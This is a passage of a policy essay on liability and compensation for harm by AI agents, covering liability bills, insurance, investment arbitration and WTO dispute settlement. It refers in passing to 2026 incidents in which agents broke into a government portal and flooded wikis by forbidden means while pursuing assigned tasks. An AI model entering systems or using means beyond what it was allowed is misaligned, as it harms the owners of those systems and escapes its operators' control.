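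In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Weil proposed using punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter, to address the risk of disasters too big for anyone to pay for. If a model has a small chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, its developer has little financial reason to worry about most of that sum, because bankruptcy would wipe out the debt. Under Weil's proposal, a court hearing a smaller case could make the company pay for the larger risk that the case had revealed. For example, Services Australia's repair bill for the Medicare portal may be small, but a Californian jury could take into account what an agent able to enter a government server might have done. A victim suing in Austria could not use this approach, since Austrian courts do not award punitive damages.

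Opponents of strict liability say it would slow useful innovation. In a debate over state AI laws, law scholar Kevin Frazier argued that differing liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replied that Frazier's preferred federal moratorium on such laws could leave a regulatory vacuum.

Critics also object to strict liability on economic grounds. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only for harm it should have prevented, whereas under strict liability it pays for all the harm it causes, so it will also do less of the activity. That is desirable if the activity mostly creates risk. But an AI developer collects only part of the benefit its models bring to others, so if it must pay for all the harm, it may develop too little. Critics also see no reason why a patient harmed by an AI system should win without proving fault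 when a patient harmed by a careless doctor must prove it.

These arguments are strong against strict liability for all AI. They are weaker where an agent enters a stranger's computer, because the computer's owner gains nothing from the agent's task and had no chance to refuse the risk.

### Who would be the operator

A tanker has one registered owner, and a reactor has one licensed operator. An AI agent may involve a developer, a deployer and a cloud company that hosts it, each in a different country. OpenAI built and ran the agents in the 2026 cases, so it would be the operator under most definitions.

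The harder case is the Singapore firm in the earlier example, which built a booking assistant on a Californian developer's model. The cloud host would be the worst party to hold liable, because it usually knows only that a customer has rented computers. The deployer resembles a ship's operator, since it decides what the agent may do and for whom. But Tran points out that deployers can be start-ups, often in poorer countries, that could not absorb a large loss. Nuclear operators, by contrast, are big and heavily capitalised. Tran calls it arguably close to infeasible to find the right place to channel liability in such a fragmented industry.

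The Future of Life Institute proposes a bill that would make developers liable and exempt deployers, hosts and users. In its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the non-profit criticises developers for using contracts to push liability on to smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the model. The bill would void such contracts. If several large developers worked on a model, a victim could claim the full loss from any of them.

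The bill protects a deployer less than the oil treaties protect a charterer. Its exemption covers only claims under the bill itself, so victims could still bring negligence claims against the company that sold the assistant. The bill also gives the developer no way to recover from a deployer that recklessly gave the agent a stranger's passwords, whereas the oil treaties preserve a shipowner's right to recover from a reckless charterer.

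Another American proposal, the AI LEAD Act, is a federal product liability bill that would let deployers ask a court to dismiss the case against them if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Deployers would still be liable for substantially modifying a system or intentionally misusing it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. The dismissal rule would suit cross-border claims if "available" meant that victims could sue the developer in their own country. If it meant only that the developer existed somewhere, the São Paulo host in the earlier example would lose its claim against the Singapore firm and have to sue the developer in California.

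### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, change and run it. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. Tanker owners do not face this problem, because a ship has one owner at a time and liability passes with the ship.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a company that releases a model strictly liable for five years for catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version, provided that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The bill applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that few companies reach. If a small firm stripped the safeguards out of a published model, the firm would therefore be outside the bill, and the original developer would be liable for what the modified model did. The developer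 could still argue that removing the safeguards was foreseeable but the particular attack was not, which is the kind of argument that strict liability was supposed to remove.

Exempting open-weight models would be worse for victims, because a company could escape liability by publishing its weights. Holding developers liable indefinitely would probably end the publication of powerful models, along with the research that depends on it. A fund is better suited to this problem because it could pay when an agent ran on a downloaded model and nobody could find the person who started it, much as the 1992 Fund paid in Tobago.

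### Whether insurers would cover agents

Insurers can price a risk when they have records of past losses, when a single event doesn't affect all their customers at once, and when the largest possible loss is limited. Ordinary AI mistakes come close to meeting these conditions. Tran notes that Lloyd's insurers have begun to cover losses from chatbot errors, where the victim and the amount lost are easy to identify.

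Agents are harder to insure. Thousands of businesses may run the same model, so one flaw could cause losses for all of them in the same week. Insurers have little history to go on, and companies keep most of it private. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers as pulling back and proposes four government measures to build a working market. If a treaty required insurance today, many deployers might therefore be unable to buy it.

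A liability cap is the usual answer when nobody will insure against a disaster. Private firms stayed out of American nuclear power in the 1950s largely for this reason, as Tran recounts. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 drew them in by combining limited private insurance with a federal guarantee. The Act now also requires every reactor owner to contribute after a serious accident at any plant. These contributions and the insurance total roughly $16 billion.

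A cap is harder to justify for the leading AI companies than for shipowners. Many tankers belong to a company that owns nothing else, so the insured sum may be all that victims could ever collect. OpenAI has far more money than a single-ship company. A cap of $100 million per incident would protect it and limit what its victims could recover, while a start-up might not be able to buy that much cover. A fairer rule would tie the cap to the company's size, as the oil treaty ties it to a ship's tonnage, and remove it more easily than the treaty does. A shipowner loses its cap only if it caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result.

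The Future of Life Institute's bill has no liability cap, no insurance requirement and no fund. The institute says a single failure could cause more harm than any insurer can cover. After a catastrophe on that scale, the developer would go bankrupt and the victims would share its remaining assets, so the bill would work mainly as a deterrent.

Dattani (2026) proposes in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that the leading AI developers insure one another, as shipowners do through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. Because the members' own money would be at stake, the insurer would have reason to enforce safety standards and review incidents. But shipping lines outnumber big AI developers by dozens to one. With only a handful of members, one disaster could exhaust the pool, and rivals might not want to show one another their failures.

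Tran doubts that governments should back such a pool. International programmes compensated people injured by COVID-19 vaccines regardless of fault, which was easy to defend because everyone needed the vaccines quickly. But private companies develop most AI for profit. Tran warns that if taxpayers covered the losses, companies would keep the gains and might take more risks.

### What would trigger payment

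The oil treaty covers contamination, reasonable measures to prevent or reduce damage, and the cost of restoring the environment, but not the loss of nature itself. A treaty on AI agents could likewise cover the cost of investigating, repairing and securing a system. Services Australia could then claim the cost of hardening its portal, even though nobody had stolen personal data. The wiki could claim the cost of restoring its pages, but not compensation for the loss of open editing.

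Defining an incident is harder. If payment depended on unauthorized access, the Medicare portal would qualify, but DseWiki might not, because it let anyone edit. If payment depended on damage alone, the fund might have to pay for every badly behaved web crawler. A definition could require that the agent acted outside the task its operator gave it and that the victim spent money as a result. But the agents on the wikis were working on their assigned tasks, though by forbidden means, so the drafters would have to decide whether breaking a task's rules counts as acting outside it.

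The number of incidents would also affect how much victims received. Under the oil treaty, several occurrences "having the same origin" count as one incident and share one cap. Suppose a company's agents cause $1 million of damage to each of 100 organisations, and the cap is $50 million. If a flaw in the model makes this a single incident, each victim recovers half its loss, unless a fund pays the rest. If it counts as 100 incidents, each victim recovers its full loss.

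High thresholds avoid most of these arguments by excluding most cases. The Future of Life Institute's bill applies to 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. None of the known 2026 incidents comes close to these thresholds. Leitner and Services Australia, whose losses are too small to sue over, would have received nothing under the bill.

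### Rivalry between states

Tran's main doubt is political. The United States and China are competing to lead in AI, and each has reasons to leave some of the cost of accidents to foreigners and to distrust what the other discloses. Countries would also disagree about how much insurance to require, since a sum that a rich country can demand might exclude poorer ones. Tran therefore describes mechanisms a treaty could combine without proposing a specific institution.

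The failed treaties support this view, because in all three the countries whose industries would have paid had little reason to join. But rivalry alone need not prevent agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted liability for space accidents in the 1970s, when each launched rockets and could be hit by the other's debris. AI agents can likewise damage both American and Chinese systems, so both countries may come to see themselves as possible victims.

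*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration, by contrast, favours holding developers liable but prefers existing law to new rules, and that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough. The United States has joined one treaty of this kind, the nuclear liability treaty that took effect in 2015, which protects American suppliers from lawsuits in other member countries after an accident abroad. AI developers might support a treaty for a similar reason if it offered them a cap on liability and predictable courts.

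Countries that mostly buy AI could also begin without the United States or China by adapting the rule for ports to AI. The EU, for example, could require every company that sells AI services there, wherever it is based, to hold an insurance certificate, and let victims claim directly from the insurer. The insurance would have to cover internal tests as well as products, since the 2026 agents were internal test versions.

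## Investment arbitration and arbitration open to victims

Governments would need years to negotiate a compensation treaty for AI. Foreign investors already have part of what such a treaty would give victims, because they can bring a claim against a government before an international tribunal without their own government's help. Most of the world's roughly 2,500 investment treaties allow this. Investors have filed more than 500 cases under them since 2017, according to *Process & Power Imbalances Exposed* (2025) by CCSI, a research centre at Columbia University.

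### From treaty to award

In an investment treaty, each state promises to treat the others' investors fairly and not to take their property without compensation. Each also agrees in advance to arbitrate with any investor who accuses it of breaking those promises. The investor accepts by filing a claim, so the two sides need no contract with each other. The investor usually doesn't have to try the local courts first.

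Before filing, the investor gives notice and waits, so that the two sides can try to settle. The investor then chooses among the procedural rules that the treaty allows. According to CCSI's *Time, Form, and Coalitions* (2026), about 60 per cent of cases use the rules of ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, and roughly a third use those of the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL).

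Three arbitrators normally hear the case. Each side picks one, and the two sides or an outside body choose the president. In *Perenco v. Ecuador*, for example, the oil company picked an English arbitrator, Ecuador picked a Canadian, and ICSID appointed a Slovak judge to preside.

An ICSID tribunal's award is close to final. A committee can annul it for a few serious defects, such as the arbitrators deciding something they had no power to decide, but cannot correct an ordinary mistake of law.

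Victims of an AI agent, such as the wiki host Helmut Leitner, would benefit from the same direct access and neutral forum, since neither a judge in Graz nor a jury in San Francisco would decide the case. Arbitration awards are also usually easier to collect abroad than court judgments.

### Counterclaims by states

Investment treaties let an investor sue a state, but most claims over harm by AI agents would be against a company. A treaty that allowed an AI company to sue Australia would not allow Australia to sue the company over the country's Medicare portal. Leitner could not bring a claim against OpenAI under such a treaty either, because Leitner has no investment in the United States and OpenAI is not a state. The Academic Forum, a group of scholars that follows the UNCITRAL reform talks, notes that people harmed by an investment typically have no access to this kind of arbitration.

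When an investor sues a state, the state can sometimes bring a counterclaim. In *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016), Spanish investors in a failed water company sued over Argentina's emergency economic measures. Argentina counterclaimed that the company had violated people's right to water by investing too little. The tribunal read the treaty as allowing the counterclaim, but dismissed it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Holding investors to account for human rights violations through counterclaims* explains that the arbitrators thought companies must not act to destroy people's rights, but found no duty on them to supply water.

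Ecuador did better against two oil companies that had run the same Amazon oilfields as partners. In *Burlington v. Ecuador* (2017), the tribunal could hear the counterclaims because the two sides had agreed to this in 2011, three years into the case. The arbitrators applied Ecuadorian law, which made oil operators strictly liable for pollution, and assessed the damage at about 40 sites, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Ecuador awarded USD41 million in counterclaim against U.S. oil and gas company* (2017).

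Perenco's contracts likewise obliged it to follow Ecuadorian law. An independent expert put the clean-up cost at almost $160 million. Earlier operators had caused some of the pollution, and evidence about their share was thin, but the tribunal reasoned that they had worked under looser rules. *Perenco Ecuador Limited v. The Republic of Ecuador* (ICSID, 2019) set the share from Perenco's period at $93.7 million and subtracted the $39.2 million Burlington had already paid. A tribunal would face the same problem if agents from several companies had damaged one website over several months.

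| Case | State's counterclaim | Awarded to the state | Awarded to the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016) | $191 million | Nothing | Nothing, though Argentina had breached the treaty |
| *Burlington v. Ecuador* (2017) | About $2.8 billion | $41 million | $380 million |
| *Perenco v. Ecuador* (2019) | About $2.5 billion | $54 million | $449 million |

Ecuador won less than 4 per cent of what it asked for. The two sides in *Perenco* together spent $34 million on the counterclaims alone. Ecuador could easily collect from Burlington, however, by deducting the money from what it owed. Oil and Gas Online's *ConocoPhillips And The Republic Of Ecuador Agree To Settlement Of ICSID Award* reports that Burlington's parent company settled for $337 million after that deduction.

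Victims may receive none of the compensation a tribunal awards to a state. Perenco and Ecuador both accepted that the compensation should go into a clean-up fund, but the tribunal declined to order this. IISD's *Substantial damages awarded to Perenco for FET breach and expropriation* (2019) reports that the tribunal did not regard monitoring how a state spends its award as part of an ICSID tribunal's role.

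Suppose South Korea banned an American company's AI agents after one of them broke into a public hospital's computer systems. If the company brought a claim under the US–Korea trade agreement, South Korea could counterclaim for the cost of restoring the hospital's records. South Korea would have to show that the company had consented to counterclaims, that this one was closely connected to the dispute over the ban, and that the company had broken a legal duty. No investment treaty sets rules for how AI companies must contain their agents, so South Korea would have to rely on its own negligence law, much as Ecuador relied on its pollution law.

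UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026) contains a draft that governments agreed in January 2026. Under it, an investor who files a claim would automatically consent to counterclaims directly connected to that claim. An AI company would then have to weigh its own liability before suing over a ban. Latin American states wanted the text to name domestic law as a source of investors' duties. The EU and Israel objected, and CCSI traces the EU's position to a Court of Justice ruling that limits how far such tribunals may interpret EU law. The compromise neither names nor excludes domestic law. The rule would bind only states that opt in.

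It also covers only duties that the investor owes "to the respondent", meaning the state. South Korea could probably claim for harm to a hospital it owned, but not for harm to a private clinic.

### When a company sues over a ban or a fine

In 2011 Australia passed a public health law requiring cigarettes to be sold in plain packets, and the Hong Kong subsidiary of the tobacco company Philip Morris sued under an investment treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of rights, because the group had moved its Australian shares to Hong Kong after the government announced the plan, when a dispute was already foreseeable. The tribunal therefore never decided whether plain packaging broke the treaty.

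In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, the tribunal decided whether public health rules breached an investment treaty. Uruguay had required health warnings covering 80 per cent of each cigarette packet and limited each brand to a single version. Philip Morris claimed about $22 million through its Swiss companies. In 2016 the tribunal ruled for Uruguay, with one arbitrator partly dissenting, because the state had acted in good faith to protect health and deserved considerable deference. It ordered the company to pay $7 million of Uruguay's costs of about $10 million. A government that bans a dangerous AI agent could rely on this decision, though the evidence that smoking kills is much stronger than the evidence about the risk from any particular AI product.

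Philip Morris sued Australia from Hong Kong because the US–Australia trade agreement does not include investor-state arbitration. American AI companies also lack access to investor-state arbitration under a US treaty in many of their largest markets.

| Host state | Can a US company bring a treaty claim directly? |
|---|---|
| Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, Germany, India, Japan, United Kingdom | No |
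| Canada | Not since July 2023 |
| Mexico | For some breaches, usually after 30 months in Mexican courts |
| Chile, Colombia, Peru, Singapore, South Korea | Yes, under trade agreements |
| Czechia, Poland, Romania and several other EU members | Yes, under older bilateral treaties |

If a developer's Singapore subsidiary owned its Australian business, the subsidiary might also be able to claim against Australia under the Trans-Pacific trade pact, which both countries have joined. But the pact lets a state refuse its protections to a foreign-owned company with no real business of its own in a member country. A group that moved its Australian shares to Singapore now, after the prime minister's public complaint about the portal, would also face the objection that defeated Philip Morris.

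The company must also have an investment in the country. A data centre clearly counts. A company that sells subscriptions from San Francisco and has no office or assets in the country would struggle to show that it had invested there.

The closest case to an AI dispute concerns a data breach affecting more than 37 million users of Coupang, an American-listed company that runs South Korea's leading online shop. In January 2026, before the Korean privacy regulator had imposed any penalty, two American investment firms with shares in Coupang announced that they intended to bring claims. Their *KORUS Notice of Intent* (2026) described the government's actions as "discriminatory, disproportionate, and pretextual". Three more groups of shareholders gave notice in February, according to The Asia Business Daily. Their 90-day waiting periods ended in the spring, so they have since been free to file.

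In June the regulator fined Coupang 423 billion won, the largest fine it has imposed on a single company. A Seoul court rejected the company's challenge to the fine on 5 November (The Korea Times, *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine*, 2026). A local court ruling does not necessarily stop shareholders from pursuing a treaty claim. If South Korea fined an AI developer over a break-in by its agent, the developer's American shareholders could use the same procedure, even if the developer preferred to apologise and pay.

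Kilic, in *Coupang v. South Korea*, warns that technology companies can use such pressure to deter government scrutiny, an effect lawyers call regulatory chill. It is hard to measure because a government that drops a law seldom admits why, but New Zealand delayed its plain packaging law partly to see how the legal challenges to Australia's turned out. The Coupang investors would answer that a government can use a real data breach as an excuse to attack a foreign company. An AI company could make the same argument if a country banned its agents but allowed a local rival's agents that had behaved just as badly.

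Governments are considering two ways to protect their right to regulate. One draft, in UNCITRAL's *Remaining provisions on procedural and cross-cutting issues* (2026), would make tribunals defer strongly to measures that protect public safety and similar aims. The other would bar claims altogether over non-discriminatory measures that a state adopted in good faith. Opponents say this bar would largely defeat the purpose of investment treaties. Governments have not agreed whether to include either provision.

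The same paper contains an optional limit on damages that would suit governments dealing with AI. Under it, tribunals could award lost future profits only after examining the facts, including whether the business had operated in the country long enough to show it was profitable. A developer that had never made money there could then recover little beyond what it had spent.

### Criticisms and reform

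States and campaigners have complained about investment arbitration for years. KNA LLP's *UNCITRAL issues draft statutes for Permanent and Appellate Tribunal* lists inconsistent awards, limited transparency, high costs and the lack of a real appeal.

Cost is the best-documented drawback. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law found in 2021 that investors spent an average of $6.4 million on a case and states $4.7 million. In *Perenco*, the company claimed $57.9 million in costs and Ecuador $31.6 million, after 11 years, more than 50 written submissions and seven hearings. The tribunal attributed much of the delay to Ecuador's refusal to follow its interim decision, which shows that a determined opponent can make a case much more expensive.

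Awards can also contradict each other. In 2001 the American businessman Ronald Lauder lost most of a claim against the Czech Republic over a television station. Ten days later, on largely the same facts, a different tribunal ruled for the Dutch company through which he held the investment. The state had to pay more than $300 million.

Critics argue that parties appoint arbitrators who are likely to agree with them, and that arbitrators want to be appointed again. In 2012 two campaign groups found that 15 arbitrators had sat in 55 per cent of the known cases. The arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg examined 34 dissenting opinions and found that the losing side had appointed nearly all of the dissenters. In *Perenco*, the company's appointee dissented from a ruling that let the counterclaim continue. The pool of arbitrators would be even smaller for AI disputes, because many people who understand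 how agents fail have worked for the companies that build them.

Secrecy is also a problem. Many hearings are closed, and UNCITRAL's transparency rules, in force since 2014, do not automatically apply to the thousands of investment treaties signed before then. If an award about harm caused by an AI agent were kept secret, the next victim would have to prove the same facts again.

Defenders reply that tribunals do not favour investors as much as critics suggest. According to the UN's trade and development body, states have won roughly 37 per cent of concluded cases and investors about 28 per cent, and most of the rest were settled or dropped. Ecuador had raised its windfall tax on oil to 99 per cent and then taken over the oilfields, so Perenco's complaint was not frivolous. Critics answer that a state can win and still be left with millions in legal costs, as Uruguay was.

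CCSI finds no good evidence that investment treaties take politics out of disputes between companies and governments. Defenders of arbitration say it keeps these disputes from becoming disputes between governments, but in the Coupang case, American tariff threats accompanied the investors' notices.

UNCITRAL's member states have worked on reform of investment arbitration since 2017. In July 2026 they adopted eleven new procedural rules, which ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) describes as mostly strengthening the position of states. The new rules supplement the UNCITRAL arbitration rules and cover matters such as evidence, costs and outside funding of claims. The states also finished the statute of an advisory centre that would help poorer countries defend themselves, but they could not choose between Bangkok and Rabat for its headquarters. The July package did not include the counterclaim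 text.

Governments are still negotiating the larger changes and aim to finish in 2027. Draft statutes would create a permanent tribunal and an appeal tribunal. CNA's *Singapore to put forward bid to host international tribunal for investment disputes* (2026) reports that Singapore said in August it would bid to host such a tribunal. According to IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* (2026), the present system of one-off tribunals is likely to remain the default unless the talks speed up. Having permanent judges would address much of the criticism about appointments and inconsistency. But the main claimants would still be investors, so Leitner would be no better off.

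### Arbitration for people who were harmed

Garment workers' unions have used arbitration against companies. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, global unions and clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which let them take unresolved disputes to binding arbitration. In 2016 two union federations brought cases against two brands, alleging that the brands had not made their suppliers repair dangerous factories on time or helped make the repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the cases without publishing the brands' names. Both cases settled, and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it to repair more than 150 factories.

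The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, launched in December 2019, offer a procedure for disputes of this kind. CILC, a Dutch legal cooperation centre, reports in *The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration Launch Report* (2025) that the project began in 2013, after the US Supreme Court closed American courts to many foreign victims in *Kiobel v. Shell*. The drafters adapted the UNCITRAL rules, which companies already know. They made hearings public by default and let the parties switch to mediation at any point. According to BCLP's *The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration*, an expedited procedure produces an award within six months, and claimants may use outside funding if they disclose the funder.

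The Rules deliberately leave "human rights" undefined, so parties could agree to use them for a dispute over a flooded wiki. A six-month procedure with public hearings would suit Leitner far better than an ICSID case. But no completed arbitration under the Rules is publicly known, and someone would still have to pay the arbitrators.

Consent is the hardest part of opening arbitration to victims. A tribunal has power only over parties that have agreed to its authority, and an agent's victim has usually never heard of the company that runs the agent. The Hague Rules do not solve this problem, because they leave the parties to arrange consent, which the drafters call "the cornerstone" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Draft arbitration rules on business and human rights*).

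The parties could agree to arbitrate after the harm occurs, as Burlington and Ecuador did over the counterclaims. A company might accept to avoid a jury and a long search through its staff messages. But it gains little by agreeing to arbitrate with someone who cannot afford to sue it, such as Leitner. Services Australia would have a better chance because it could credibly threaten to sue.

Companies could also agree in advance with an organisation that represents likely victims. The Bangladeshi workers had not signed the Accord, but unions signed it and brought the cases on their behalf. Website owners have no union, and although an association of universities or web hosts might represent some of them, many small sites would be left out.

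The third possibility is to copy investment treaties, in which a state offers to arbitrate with investors it has never dealt with. An AI company could likewise publish a standing offer to arbitrate with anyone its agents harm. The offer should bind only the company, so that victims can still go to court instead. Otherwise it would resemble the terms of service that force customers into private arbitration.

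Few companies would volunteer to offer victims arbitration, so governments might have to require it as a condition of selling AI services. There is a precedent in American law, which requires companies that register a pesticide using a competitor's safety data to accept binding arbitration over what they owe for it. The Supreme Court upheld that scheme in 1985, but it covered only the price of data between rival firms. A company facing an open-ended damages claim would have a stronger argument that the law was denying it a proper court.

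The offer would also have to cover every company involved. In the earlier example, a booking agent built by a Singapore firm on a Californian developer's model harmed a server host in São Paulo. If only the Singapore firm had made the offer, it could blame the developer, and the tribunal could not order the developer to pay or to produce its safety tests. The host would then have to bring a new claim in a Californian court.

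## Dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the treaties under which its more than 160 members open their markets to one another. Governments accept its jurisdiction over trade disputes when they join, so they cannot refuse a case brought by another member, whereas an AI company can refuse to arbitrate with someone its agents have harmed. Members have started over 640 WTO cases since 1995, far more than states have ever taken to the International Court of Justice.

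### From complaint to retaliation

A case starts with consultations, in which the two governments normally have 60 days to settle. If they fail, the complainant can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all WTO members, for a panel. The panel, usually three trade experts, hears both sides and writes a report.

The defendant can block the first request for a panel. The United States did so on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), when Brazil challenged American tariffs of 25 and 12.5 per cent. If Brazil asks again, only a consensus of all the members, including Brazil, can stop the request. The same rule applies when the committee adopts the panel's report and when it authorises retaliation. Approval is practically automatic because the winning state would have to join the consensus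 against it.

Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members, three of whom hear each case. If the defendant loses, it must change the offending law or practice, usually within a "reasonable period" that an arbitrator can set. The original panel can rule on whether the defendant has complied. If it hasn't, the complainant can ask for permission to retaliate by suspending some of its own obligations, for example by raising tariffs on the defendant's exports. The retaliation may not exceed the trade the complainant is losing, and arbitrators settle any disagreement about the amount. The WTO does not impose fines or order damages.

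### What could come before a panel

WTO panels judge the laws and practices of governments. OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal was not a government law or practice, and no WTO rule makes the United States responsible for what its companies' agents do abroad. Only governments can bring cases, so the wiki host Helmut Leitner could not file one.

An AI case is much more likely to start with a company that a foreign government has shut out of its market. The company would have to persuade its own government to complain about, say, a ban on foreign agents or a licensing scheme with stricter tests for foreign developers than for local ones. Unlike investment arbitration, this route makes the company depend on its government, but it does not require an office or data centre in the country concerned.

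A government can occasionally lose a WTO case for failing to act against a private company. From 2017 a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ retransmitted the sports channels of beIN, a Qatari company, to viewers in Saudi Arabia. The WTO's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, requires members to have criminal penalties for wilful copyright piracy on a commercial scale. In 2020 a panel found that Saudi Arabia had broken this rule by not applying such penalties to beoutQ.

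If a foreign company's agents copied publishers' archives and the company's government refused to prosecute, the publishers' country could try the same argument. It would have to show that the copying was wilful, which is as hard to prove here as in a hacking case. Even if it won, the other government would only have to change its practice, and the publishers would receive nothing. The WTO has no comparable rule on hacking or on flooding a wiki.

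### Blocking a foreign agent service

Suppose Australia had responded to the portal breach by making internet providers block OpenAI's commercial agents, while other companies' agents, including Australian ones, stayed on sale. The United States could complain under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS).

Each member's GATS schedule lists the service sectors it has opened to foreign suppliers. These schedules mostly date from the 1990s and do not mention AI agents. The United States would rely on Australia's broad commitments on computer services. Australia might answer that an agent that books medical appointments or trades shares belongs under health or finance, where it promised less. No panel has classified an AI agent, but earlier rulings favour a broad reading. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered music sold online,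 rejecting China's argument that it covered only physical products.

If the commitment covers agents, a complete block would probably breach it. The United States could also argue discrimination, since Australia would be treating OpenAI worse than similar suppliers. Australia would reply that a company whose agent broke into a government server is not similar. But the agent that broke in was an internal version, and Australia would be blocking the public one.

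#### The public order exception

A member may break its GATS commitments if this is necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. The public order exception requires a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. To decide whether a measure is necessary, panels consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. A related exception covers measures needed to enforce laws on privacy or safety.

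Protecting government health systems from intruders is an important aim. The United States would propose alternatives to a ban, such as requiring OpenAI to keep logs, report incidents and stop its agents from visiting government sites. Australia could reply that OpenAI's late notice gives it little reason to rely on the company's reports. Australia would not have to negotiate first. In the gambling case described below, the Appellate Body held that talks are not an alternative to a ban, because their outcome is uncertain.

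The ban must also avoid arbitrary discrimination, and this is where Australia's case would be weakest. Anthropic's agents have also compromised other organisations, so a panel would ask why Australia had blocked only OpenAI. Australia could much more easily defend a rule requiring all agents, including Australian ones, to pass the same containment tests.

#### The security exception

GATS also lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations. The wording closely follows an older exception for trade in goods, which a panel first interpreted in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019).

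From 2016 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that the panel could not review a decision about its own security, and the United States, though not a party, also argued that each state must judge this for itself. The panel disagreed and held that a panel can decide objectively whether an emergency exists. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, the threat of it, or serious tension or instability in or around a state. A state facing an emergency has wide freedom to choose its response, as long as it acts in good faith and the response is plausibly connected to the emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had clearly amounted to an emergency since 2014.

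Australia would probably fail this test. Reading files on a statistics portal is far from armed conflict, and Australia and the United States are allies. The exception would be more useful to a country that blocked AI agents from a hostile state's company during a military crisis.

However, the United States would find it awkward to ask a panel to second-guess Australia's use of the security exception. In 2022 panels rejected its claim that the exception covered its own tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States insisted that they had no authority to decide the matter.

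### *US – Gambling*

The WTO case closest to a dispute over AI services is Antigua and Barbuda's complaint against the United States over online gambling. In the 1990s Antigua licensed online casinos and bookmakers whose customers were largely American, but US law prohibited much of this business. Antigua complained that the United States had promised to open its market for recreational services, and the US government replied that it had never meant to include gambling.

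| Step | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Antigua requests consultations | March 2003 | No settlement |
| Panel report | November 2004 | Antigua wins |
| Appeal report | April 2005 | Antigua wins on narrower grounds |
| Deadline to comply | April 2006 | United States misses it |
| Panel on compliance | March 2007 | United States has not complied |
| Arbitration on the amount | December 2007 | Retaliation of up to $21 million a year |
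| Authority to retaliate | January 2013 | No known use |

*Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, the case file of the Office of the US Trade Representative, shows how the appeal changed the result. The Appellate Body agreed that the American schedule covered gambling, whatever the government had intended. It also agreed with the United States that three federal gambling laws were necessary to protect public morals or public order. But the United States had not shown that it applied these laws equally to foreign and American companies, because another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.

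That narrow ground reduced what Antigua could claim. According to the WTO's *United States* (2007), Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year, assuming that the United States would have complied by opening its whole market for remote gambling. The United States said that it could have complied by opening only horse-race betting. The arbitrators, with one disagreeing, based their figure on horse racing and arrived at $21 million a year, about 0.6 per cent of the claim.

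Antigua then had to find a way to retaliate. A complainant should first suspend obligations in the sector where it was harmed, then elsewhere under the same treaty, and only then under another treaty. Antigua argued that shutting out American entertainment services would deprive its own residents and barely affect the United States. The arbitrators allowed it to suspend American intellectual property rights, which a different treaty protects. It could, for example, have let a local website sell American films without paying the studios.

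Antigua never did this. American officials warned in 2013 that it would amount to government-authorised piracy and would scare off investors, and Antigua depends heavily on American tourists. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported that Antigua put its losses at $200 million and that the United States had offered about $2 million. In 2024 the American ambassador hinted at a settlement that might include more than money (Antigua News, *US Could Offer Concessions to Resolve Long-Standing Gaming Dispute*, 2024). Officials later put the total at about $500 million and said that "another generation" might have to finish the fight (Caribbean Life, *Antigua says the US will never repay it*). The United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026 (Wilkinson, *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming*, 2026).

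The WTO award only allows Antigua to suspend obligations worth up to $21 million in any year. It did not create a debt, although Antigua often describes this money as one. The annual limit suggests that Antigua cannot carry unused amounts into later years.

The United States also moved to withdraw its gambling commitment, as ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* describes. GATS allows this if the withdrawing member negotiates compensation with affected members. A country that lost a case over AI agents could do the same with its commitment on computer services, but it would owe far more compensation because so much trade depends on that commitment.

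#### Retaliation by small states

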